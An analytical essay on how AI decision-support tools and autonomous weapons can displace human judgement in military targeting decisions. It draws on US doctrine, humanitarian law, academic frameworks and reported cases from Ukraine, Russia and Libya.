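# How AI Displaces Human Judgement in Decisions to Use Force

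## How a decision to use force is made

Military targeting involves choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and checking the result. It takes many people, including commanders, planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers and the crews who fire. Militaries use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance data and propose targets. They also use it in some weapons that, once a person has switched them on, select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, links the recent attention to targeting software to its reported use by Israel in Gaza and by belligerents in the Russia–Ukraine war.

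This section follows one strike through the use-of-force decision cycle, from setting aims to checking the result, to show what such machines take over. National manuals divide the cycle differently; the terms below come from US doctrine. Suppose that rockets are landing on a port city and the defending air force wants to stop them. A camera on a reconnaissance aircraft picks up a long truck under some trees, close to a farmhouse. The truck could be a rocket launcher or a timber lorry.

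### Aims, orders and law

Well before the camera sees anything, political leaders have settled what the operation is for, and commanders have turned that into objectives. Somebody has to work out what an attack would achieve. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target matters only as far as it supports something the enemy has or does that the commander needs to affect. If the aim is to protect the port, it is worth looking for launchers and perhaps for the depots that supply them. Attacking a barracks on another front may be lawful but do nothing to protect the port.

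Commanders also issue rules of engagement, which set when and within what limits their forces may fight. These rules combine law with national policy and the needs of the mission, so a government can forbid its forces to do something the law permits. This stage determines what the force may attack and with whose permission. According to the U.S. Air Force, the authority to strike some sensitive targets may rest with someone above the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation.

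The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), sets the outer limits on decisions to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists three basic rules for the conduct of hostilities: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. All three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law. Distinction requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Article 51 of the Protocol, as quoted by the Israeli human-rights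 organisation HaMoked). Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and to choose means that limit the harm.

Article 57 of the Protocol, which Quéguiner reproduces in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It is disputed whether a machine could ever carry out these assessments. The rules clearly apply together. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that an attack on a genuine military objective may still be unlawful because of its effect on civilians. Proving that the truck is a launcher therefore satisfies distinction, but those planning the attack must still consider its effect on the farmhouse.

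### One strike through the kill chain

In US usage, the targeting part of the cycle has six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's Chief of Staff, who predicted in October 1996 that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

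A force can go through these steps slowly or quickly. In deliberate targeting, there is time to put the target into a plan. Air staffs usually have about five days' worth of orders in progress at once, from the one they are assessing to the one for which they are still setting objectives. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for the plan, such as the truck. The steps are essentially the same, but the staff may have only minutes to complete them.

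Commanders tell analysts and sensor crews what to look for and where. Finding starts when one of them notices something that fits, such as a long shape under trees. At this stage, the question is only whether it deserves a closer look. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint targeting, staff may treat the object as a potential target for immediate work, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching it, or discard it. They may also enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things the force must not attack.

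To fix the target, the staff turn more sensors towards the truck to confirm that it is the right vehicle and to locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. They base positive identification on observable features such as the truck's shape or electronic emissions. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what its crew intends. A good camera may be enough to identify the type, but the staff usually have to infer intent, for instance from how the vehicle moves in relation to friendly troops. They also estimate how long the truck will remain open to attack, since it could drive away.

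Much of tracking is probably clerical, but someone has to be sure that the truck on the screen at noon is the same one as at ten. If the crew lose it when it passes under a bridge, they will likely have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. Tracking also helps them work out who is near the truck. For example, they may have seen two adults and a child go into a nearby farmhouse since the morning, but not seen them come out.

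Most of the weighing happens in the fourth step, called "target". The staff first check that attacking the truck would still serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and that no restriction protects the truck. They compare the weapons within reach, estimate the harm each would do to nearby people and buildings, and recommend an option. Someone with the authority to approve the attack then approves or refuses it. That person has to judge whether destroying one launcher is worth the harm to the people in the farmhouse, and whether the force can wait, since the truck may move to an empty road in an hour or fire at the port in ten minutes.

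The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commanders to weigh the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of leaving a time-sensitive target alone, but doctrine gives no formula for doing so. They expect the balance to vary with the kind of conflict. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call for slower, more detailed coordination.

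At the engage step, a controller sends the order, and the crew must receive and understand it. They also consider whether anything has changed. Under US doctrine, identification continues throughout the engagement, so a crew who see the child run out of the farmhouse have a reason to query the order or break off.

The initial assessment after the strike covers only whether the weapon hit the truck and roughly how much damage it did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack. A fuller study of the results, including harm to civilians, comes later and is used in the next round of planning.

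No single person makes the decision in this account. One person chose the objectives, another judged the shape to be a launcher, a third estimated the damage, and the officer who approved the strike relied on all three. Blanchard and Bruun describe the use of force as the product of many interdependent decisions, some made long before the attack. Who has the authority to approve an attack also varies. Once the joint force commander has approved a planned mission, the authority to engage normally passes to the crews flying it. If a target appears mid-mission, a crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft.

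The steps can also overlap. An armed, remotely piloted aircraft can find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and its crew may then attack after a much shorter approval process because the sensor and weapon are on the same aircraft. None of this requires AI. The U.S. Air Force warns that haste leaves staff less time to coordinate, and that crews may attack with poorly suited munitions, increasing the risk to bystanders and friendly troops. It also warns that people preoccupied with the daily pace of operations can fall into "blind target servicing", striking one target after another without a strategy.

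### Drones, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

People often discuss three kinds of system as if they were one. They differ in how much of the truck's story they take over.

A drone is a vehicle with nobody on board, but that alone reveals very little about who decides to use force. A pilot at a distant console may steer the aircraft by hand, identify a truck on a video feed and release the weapon, in which case people make every decision. According to an explainer by the news outlet Anews, many military drones work this way, leaving targeting and the use of force entirely to an operator.

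An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored pattern of sensor data that represents a type of target. Suppose the air force had no link to the valley and instead sent a munition to circle there with a profile for rocket launchers. People would still have set the aim, chosen the area and approved the type of target, but nobody would have looked at this particular truck or farmhouse. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between general and particular decisions. People decide in advance on a kind of target, and the weapon determines which individual object fits. The person who launches the weapon may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

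*Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because they select their own targets. A missile that steers itself towards a vehicle that a person has picked out does not qualify, however sophisticated its guidance. The same missile can be classified differently depending on how it is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a missile able to recognise tanks. If an operator identifies a specific tank and fires at it, the US military counts the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to loiter over an area without identifying a specific tank, the US military may count it as autonomous.

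Setting a target profile is different from choosing a target. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on these weapons, still classified a weapon as autonomous if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with an agreed characterization of the weapons, as its chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

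Autonomy in this sense does not depend on AI, and some classifications include landmines, which have a trigger but no software. Most current concern is that machine learning may let weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and pick out individual people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that forces already use autonomous weapons in battle, though public information often does not show how much people were involved in a given attack.

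Decision-support systems are computer tools that gather and interpret data but leave the attack to people. Blanchard and Bruun sort their functions into describing, predicting and recommending. In the rocket campaign, one program might flag the truck among thousands of images, another might forecast where launchers will appear next, and a third might rank the day's targets or suggest a munition. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones use machine learning and large language models. An autonomous weapon acts only during the mission, but militaries can use decision support at almost any stage of the cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. Blanchard and Bruun judge that its use in setting a campaign's overall aims is still more aspiration than fact.

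If an autonomous weapon wrongly matches the timber lorry to its launcher profile, it attacks the lorry unless something interrupts it. The same mistake by a decision-support program causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it.

The three kinds overlap in practice. A drone can be an autonomous weapon, and a pilot flying a drone by hand may be looking for a truck that software had proposed as a target.

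### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes how much control a person has over the system. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take any action until that human approves it. A human is on the loop if the system acts without approval but the human watches it and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is running.

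The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, illustrates the first two arrangements. In manual mode, the system detects and selects an incoming object and the operator engages it, so the operator is in the loop. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without waiting for the operator, and a crew who supervise it and can still call off a shot are on the loop. A buried landmine is the simplest case of a human out of the loop, since the soldier who laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away when somebody steps on it.

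US policy still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous. The definition the United States submitted to the UN talks expressly includes systems that an operator can override. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit a particular use of a machine better than the machine itself. A Patriot crew, for example, can move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting.

The labels describe only whether a person can act at the moment force is released. An officer who approves a strike on the truck is in the loop whether they studied the farmhouse for an hour or only glanced at a name on a list. Displacement, where a person's reasoning no longer helps explain why this target was struck, can therefore occur even with a human in the loop.

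## What it means for a machine to displace human judgement

A fire-control computer calculates where a shell will land, which gunners once did by hand. It takes over part of a decision, but a person still decides whether to fire and at what. Displacement goes further, because no person's reasoning helps explain the choice of target. Breaking a decision into its parts helps distinguish displacement from ordinary assistance.

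### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI will make people more important in war. Machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, but a prediction is of little use without good data and someone to say why it matters.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting where the next one will appear. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

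In the earlier example of the truck under the trees, the camera supplies data, and the software may predict a 90 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher. That prediction does not settle whether to fire. If the commander will not attack when there is more than a one-in-twenty chance of having the wrong vehicle, she refuses at 90 per cent. Better software might raise the figure to 97 per cent, and she would then weigh the harm to the family in the farmhouse. The software changes the estimate, but the commander sets the limit. Commanders seldom put such a limit into numbers, and the law does not require them to, but whoever approves a strike accepts some risk of error.

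Automated detection increases the need for human judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. If software flags a thousand possible launchers a day where analysts used to find ten, someone has to judge how much each of the thousand matters.

One exception matters a good deal for weapons. If people can define in advance exactly when to act, a machine can apply that one judgement to any number of cases. The commander could enter her limits into the system and let it fire on whatever meets them. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, which Goldfarb wrote with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, makes the same exception in an economic model. In the model, when very many situations are possible, how better prediction affects the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether it enables automated decisions.

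Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such cases to be rare in war, where data are patchy and aims are often disputed. They see logistics and administration as good candidates for full automation, and leave strategy and command to people. Their example of a clear goal with poor data is a targeting error, in which a weapon carries out a well-defined instruction on the wrong people.

All this concerns the need for judgement in war, which may exceed the supply. Judgement could easily become both more valuable and scarcer. For example, checking a thousand flagged trucks carefully may take a hundred officers when the headquarters has only four. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that clear judgement may be lacking in war.

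### Forming the belief and making the choice

The scheme fits awkwardly with ordinary English. An analyst who studies the picture and concludes that the shape is a launcher has used her judgement in the everyday sense, but under the scheme her conclusion is a prediction. Goldfarb has described judgement as "anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*. On that definition, a machine could supply every factual conclusion behind a strike without displacing any human judgement.

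*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) distinguishes epistemic authority from normative authority. Epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which something important depends. Normative authority is the right and power to make the morally and legally weighty choice. A machine can take over either. In the truck example, the analyst who decides that the truck is a launcher has epistemic authority, and the officer who decides that destroying it is worth the danger to the farmhouse has normative authority.

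Davidovic points out that philosophers usually use "epistemic authority" differently, to mean a source reliable enough that others have good reason to defer to it. A very accurate classifier might be an authority in that sense while the analyst still has the duty to form a belief about the truck. The analyst gives up that duty only when she stops forming her own belief and just passes on the classifier's label.

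In practice the two kinds of authority overlap. Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop looking, and that depends both on what the evidence supports and on how much risk to impose on the people in the farmhouse. If a program stops searching at 90 per cent confidence and no person chose that figure, the program has settled a small part of the moral question as well as the factual one.

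Davidovic also proposes that any standard of human control must at least require human judgement to be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. She means explanation in the everyday sense, as what people would point to first if asked why events turned out as they did. It is not enough for a person to be a but-for cause, meaning that the strike would not have happened without their act. Every officer who presses "approve" meets that condition, and so might the electrician who keeps the power on at headquarters.

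### Types and levels of automation

Engineers had already worked out a way to describe how much of a task a machine performs. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each one a little or a lot, independently of the others. The model gives quite different profiles for three systems that might deal with the truck.

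| Function | Drone flown by hand | Software that ranks targets | Munition circling with a target profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pilot points the camera | Software picks out images from many sensors | Weapon's sensors search the area |
| Analysing information | Crew recognise a launcher | Software labels and scores the truck | Weapon compares the truck with its profile |
| Selecting a decision | Officer weighs the attack | Officer approves or refuses a proposal | Weapon attacks what matches |
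| Carrying out the action | Pilot releases the weapon | Crew release the weapon | Weapon steers itself and detonates |

The three engineers use a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, and at level five it carries out that option if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level ten the computer acts without regard to the person. A human in the loop roughly means level five or below, and a human on the loop means about level six.

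The loop labels cover only the last two rows of the table. At level five, an officer may have a full right to refuse a proposal that software put together from images that software selected. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended particular caution about automating decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, which is sensible in air traffic control, one of the settings they had in mind. But a force could follow this advice fully, automate everything up to the decision, and leave its officer with very little to reason about.

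The general term "AI" hides these differences. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems from intelligence processing to swarms and logistics, and argues that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. For example, a criticism of how software selects images does not apply to a program that only steers a missile to a target a person chose.

### Help, delegation, earlier judgement and speed

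Software assists an analyst when she can still test its result and reject it for her own reasons. If it flags a truck, for example, she can open the image, see timber stakes along the bed and reject the match. The software may also enlarge her part in the decision, for instance by reminding her who went into a farmhouse that morning. It displaces her judgement if she stops checking its results. One cause is automation bias, an over-reliance on recommendations, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) discuss alongside the opposite fault of distrusting the machine too soon.

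A machine can also take full control of an action without displacing any judgement that matters. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft's nose better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches closely and remains responsible. Kahn is right that hands on the controls are a poor measure of responsibility. But the angle has a correct value, and people have already decided the purpose of the flight. Whether destroying a launcher justifies destroying a farmhouse is a different sort of question, and Kahn accepts that AI also pushes "elements of judgment" deeper into the machine.

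Delegation to a subordinate moves judgement from one person to another. A colonel who tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge may not know which vehicles he will fire on. Her reasoning explains why he is at the bridge, and his explains why he fired on a particular truck. If she gives the same order to a machine, no person's reasoning explains why it fired on that truck. Davidovic argues that agents built on large language models interpret orders much as the lieutenant does, and she counts this as displacement because a person used to do the interpreting. A machine that interprets orders well may produce good results, but the explanation for its choice of target still lacks a person's reasoning.

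Rules and designs are harder to classify because they contain human judgements, made in advance. Kahn's history of guided weapons shows how people have come to make these judgements earlier. With the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, operators marked the target with a laser. The satellite-guided kits of the late 1990s needed only coordinates. In both cases, a person had chosen a specific target. The target-recognition systems now in development let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box" in which to attack them. The operators' judgement, however good, then explains why the weapon searches a particular valley for launchers, but not why it identified a particular truck as one.

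Defenders of such systems can reply that the judgement designers, testers and commanders exercise before the launch is enough. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but argues that human intent can become so remote from the outcome that it no longer explains it. She admits that how remote is too remote is among the most important questions in the debate. She thinks the answer should depend partly on why people wanted human judgement, for example for safety or so that someone is responsible. That seems reasonable, though it means two people can accept her test and draw the line in different places.

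Speed alone does not displace human judgement, but it can remove the chance to check. A gunner with only four seconds can still hold fire on seeing a white flag, while an officer with a whole afternoon may never open the file. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgement may become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Determining whether this has happened requires knowing what the person could still notice and act on in the time available, not just how much time they had.

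### Four cases

The definition is easier to apply if we imagine a fact that ought to stop the strike and ask whether the strike would have been stopped because someone noticed or heard about that fact and reconsidered.

The fact must be one that people doing the job could have discovered. If a child is asleep in the farmhouse cellar and nobody could have known, the strike would go ahead however the decision was made. Without this limit, every unlucky attack would count as displacement. The words "through a person" also mean that displacement does not prove error. A munition that breaks off its attack when its sensors detect a child might protect civilians better than a tired crew, even though no person made that judgement.

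A landmine is the plainest case of a machine displacing human judgement, and the displacement is complete. A soldier buries one beside a track that enemy patrols use, and a month later a farmer treads on it. If the soldier had known that farmers used the track, he might have chosen another place. But once he had buried the mine, his judgement could no longer prevent the explosion, even if the patrols had moved away or the war had ended. His reasoning explains why the mine was by the track, but not why it killed the farmer.

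Suppose a soldier obeys a lawful order to fire on a building that holds an enemy mortar. He has not weighed the military advantage, and his reasoning would explain little about why the force attacked that building. His officer's reasoning would explain it, and she would cancel the order if she learned that the mortar crew had left and a family had moved in. The soldier is also a safeguard, because he may see children at the window and hold his fire. But most of the human judgement in this attack is the officer's, so it would be a mistake to look for it only in the person who pulls the trigger.

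Davidovic gives the example of a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a man with murder. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the man was near the scene, and that the man owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon, but leaves out that video supports his alibi. She charges him, and he turns out to be innocent. Davidovic argues that anyone trying to explain the mistake would look to what the police officer left out, not to the fact that the prosecutor wrote and filed the charges. Davidovic thinks an officer who reasons from data that a machine has selected is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

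The question about changed facts gives a mixed result. The prosecutor might well have dropped the case if the file had said that the gun was of the wrong type, so she was exercising judgement on the facts in the file. She could not exercise it on the alibi, which was not in the file. Her judgement was therefore displaced for some facts and not others, which is probably usual for people who depend on a filter.

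The example also shows that Davidovic's test is loosely stated. She first requires human judgement to be a "key part" of the explanation, but when discussing the prosecutor she asks that it at least form a part. The prosecutor passes the weaker version, because her reading of the file helps to explain the charge, but fails the stronger one. The case also differs from one involving a machine because the police officer chose to omit the alibi, so human judgement, though bad, still explains the outcome. If a program had omitted it instead, human judgement would not explain the omission unless somebody had designed the program to leave out alibis.

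People can lack a decisive fact even when no such program is involved. After a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, public attention turned to AI targeting. Marijan notes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence as the more likely cause. If so, whoever approved the strike may have been in the prosecutor's position because of an old record.

The last case is an officer who approves all two hundred proposals that reach him in a month. If he read each one, all were sound, and he would have refused any that showed an ambulance, then he still exercised judgement, because a fact that ought to stop a strike would have led him to refuse it. A colleague who approved the same two hundred without reading them would have an identical record, so approval rates cannot be used to distinguish the two. Their superiors could find out more by adding some bad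 proposals to the queue in an exercise, or by checking whether the officers opened the images and had time to study them.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

The careful officer passes the test about changed facts but may fail Davidovic's stronger test, which looks for the key part of an explanation. Asked why the force struck the truck, most people would begin with the software that found it and the commander who wanted launchers destroyed. They would mention the officer's readiness to refuse late, if at all, just as nobody mentions the lifeguard when explaining why a swimmer reached the shore. Yet it seems odd to say that a machine has displaced the officer when he is doing exactly what his post requires. For this kind of safeguard, the test about changed facts is the better guide, and the stronger test can mislead.

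Few officers will be as reliable as that one. Suppose an officer tested with planted bad proposals catches six in ten. His reasoning then affects some strikes and not others, and any catch rate chosen as the point at which he is displaced would be arbitrary. It also matters which proposals he misses. Random misses suggest that he is tired or hurried, but if he misses every case in which the software has confused a lorry with a launcher, he has no independent view of the thing he most needs to check.

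The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. "Why did they attack launchers in this valley?" can be answered with a human's reasons even when the munition is fully autonomous, but "Why did it hit this truck at 11.40?" may have no such answer. Davidovic's everyday notion of explanation does not settle which question to ask. The question about the truck is surely the relevant one for the people in the farmhouse and for anyone checking whether the attacker distinguished a launcher from a lorry, while the general question is the relevant one for someone asking whether the campaign was worth fighting.

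When several people contribute to a decision, it can be difficult to tell how far a machine caused their failure. Suppose one analyst saw the truck stop at a sawmill, another saw a covered load, and the approving officer saw only a software summary that read "vehicle of interest". Each reasoned well about the information they had, but nobody put it together, so they missed the fact that should have stopped the strike. Headquarters missed facts in this way long before they had such software. How far the software caused the failure depends on whether the same staff would have connected the two analysts' reports without it.

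## Drones and autonomous weapons that choose their own targets

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon sets a target profile, an area and a length of time. The weapon then uses its sensors to select targets within those limits, so the person makes their final decision before anyone knows what it will hit.

A target profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, so engineers cannot simply enter "enemy rocket launcher". They enter a shape, a heat pattern, a radio emission or a way of moving, and hope that launchers have it and other things do not. How well this works depends on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a munition recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a valley with two launchers and ten lorries, about one match in twenty will be a lorry. Over a road with two launchers, where two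 hundred lorries pass while the munition circles, it will match about two lorries and 1.9 launchers, so slightly more than half its matches will be wrong. The same software therefore makes a larger share of errors depending on where people send the munition and how long they let it stay, because more lorries pass every hour.

The human decision therefore moves earlier and becomes more general, though either change can happen without the other. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes how, before a mission, an operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone, receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the target and the flight minute by minute. People make that decision long before the drone arrives,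 but they make it about one known site. If a crew sends a munition to look for "trucks" and it strikes two minutes later, the crew has decided late, but about a whole class of objects. Generality probably displaces judgement more, since nobody reasons about the individual truck at all. Deciding early has the same problem as laying a landmine, because the facts can change after the person has decided.

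### What the last human decision covers

| Weapon | What the last human decision covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence | That the ship faces a threat and the gun may fire by itself | Which incoming object it fires on, and when |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | The area, the kind of radar and the time in the air | Which radar it hits, and what is beside it |
| Drone with final guidance | One particular vehicle or position | The last stretch of flight and the exact point of impact |
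| Drone that searches for a class of target | The area and the types of object | Which object it hits, when, and who is near it |
| Swarm | The area, the types of object and perhaps the number of drones | The same, and also how the drones share out the targets |

Ship defence is the oldest and least disputed case. In automatic mode, a gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx fires at objects that its radar detects approaching the ship fast and on a threatening course. Very few harmless things at sea behave like that, so the officer who switches the gun on has a good idea of what it will shoot at, though she can still be wrong. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some rounds struck the Missouri.

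A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that can circle before it dives on a target. Israel's Harpy looks for the emissions of air-defence radars. Few civilian objects emit such signals, so this target profile helps a fair amount in distinguishing military targets from civilian objects. It cannot assess proportionality, which requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. If the radar stands next to a farmhouse, the signal does not reveal the farmhouse, and only the choice of search area can protect the family there.

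Final guidance differs from autonomous target selection, although news reports often describe the two in the same terms. A pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and confirms it as the target, and the software then steers the drone to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the US definition, this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack in the last seconds, and the drone may hit something that nobody selected. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), an Institute for the Study of War report, describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. That was a failure to carry out a human decision, perhaps most comparable to a shell landing short.

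When a drone that searches for a class of target matches the wrong object, the mistake is of a different kind, because the drone wasn't carrying out a human decision about that object. If six drones in a swarm share information and divide the targets among themselves, they may also determine how many vehicles the force attacks in one village. A commander would normally want to make that decision by weighing the total harm there, not just the harm from each strike.

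### The evidence from Ukraine and Russia

Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure covers all drones, including those that pilots fly by hand. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones, and its forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer told journalists that the technology was still "raw", and a front-line user also called it "raw" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*. Stepanenko judged in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

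That judgement is now out of date for final guidance. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalled a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which he said his unit could not have hit without the extra guidance. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, claimed in September 2026 that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* ("The drone itself finds and destroys the target") repeats the claim without giving a starting figure, and Brave1 says it aims to spread the technology as widely as possible.

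According to the most quoted figures, from a CSIS study, about 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. The study bases these figures on agreement among interviewees from several military organisations and companies, and provides no strike records. Some companies of this kind sell autonomous navigation systems.

The success rate without final guidance is also uncertain. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave 30 to 50 per cent for manually flown drones in general, according to an earlier Reuters report cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rate of 75 per cent is five times as high as 15 per cent, but less than twice as high as 40.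 "Success" is also loosely defined, since operators count on hitting the tank or trench somewhere, not at its weakest point. Final guidance very likely helps a good deal, especially for average pilots, but these figures cannot show how much.

Brave1 and the defence ministry have since run a trial under fixed conditions. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven companies passed, which suggests progress, since in May 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer had complained that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. But passing required only two hits in three attempts, so a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. RBC-Ukraine's report on the trial mentions no jamming or decoys.

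It is also unclear whether the pilot or the software picked out the vehicle. According to the headline, the drone did. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* quotes the ministry as requiring each drone to "detect and acquire" the target, which could mean that the software searched for it or that the pilot started the lock. If the pilot marked the vehicle, the trial tested only final guidance. A search by the software would have tested target selection, though on a range where there may have been little else to find.

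Evidence that drones choose targets in combat is thin. The most specific claim concerns a Russian model that a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed in May 2025. According to Stepanenko, the drone reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. But the expert was observing from the side under attack, and while captured parts can show that a drone is able to select a target, they can hardly show whether a Russian operator approved a given strike. In Ukraine, a start-up reported the first combat trial of its "mother drone", which carries two smaller attack drones. Three days later, a Ukrainian minister announced that such a craft could find and strike targets by itself. Stepanenko says it is unclear how autonomous either country's systems really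 are.

An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says he sees AI selecting targets in practically every Ukrainian video of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. He could be mistaken, because footage of a drone diving at a lorry looks much the same whether a pilot or the software picked the lorry. CSIS found that people still made engagement decisions and that Ukrainian swarms had not gone beyond small experiments. This may change, as President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

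### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts say the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon took place in Libya in 2020. They rely on a few sentences that a United Nations panel of experts on Libya published in March 2021. The panel wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating convoys with combat drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. It added that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

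The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets during these attacks. The same model can also attack under an operator's control. The panel also did not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, since its account of the attacks groups the munition with ordinary drones. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The episode shows little more than that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was probably present in a war.

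### The Bullfrog gun

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount, to defend its units against drones. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the system detects, tracks and aims at drones automatically. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, puts the cost of a kill as low as $10, whereas some interceptor missiles cost around $4 million. The Marines have ordered a prototype, but the company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed the gun.

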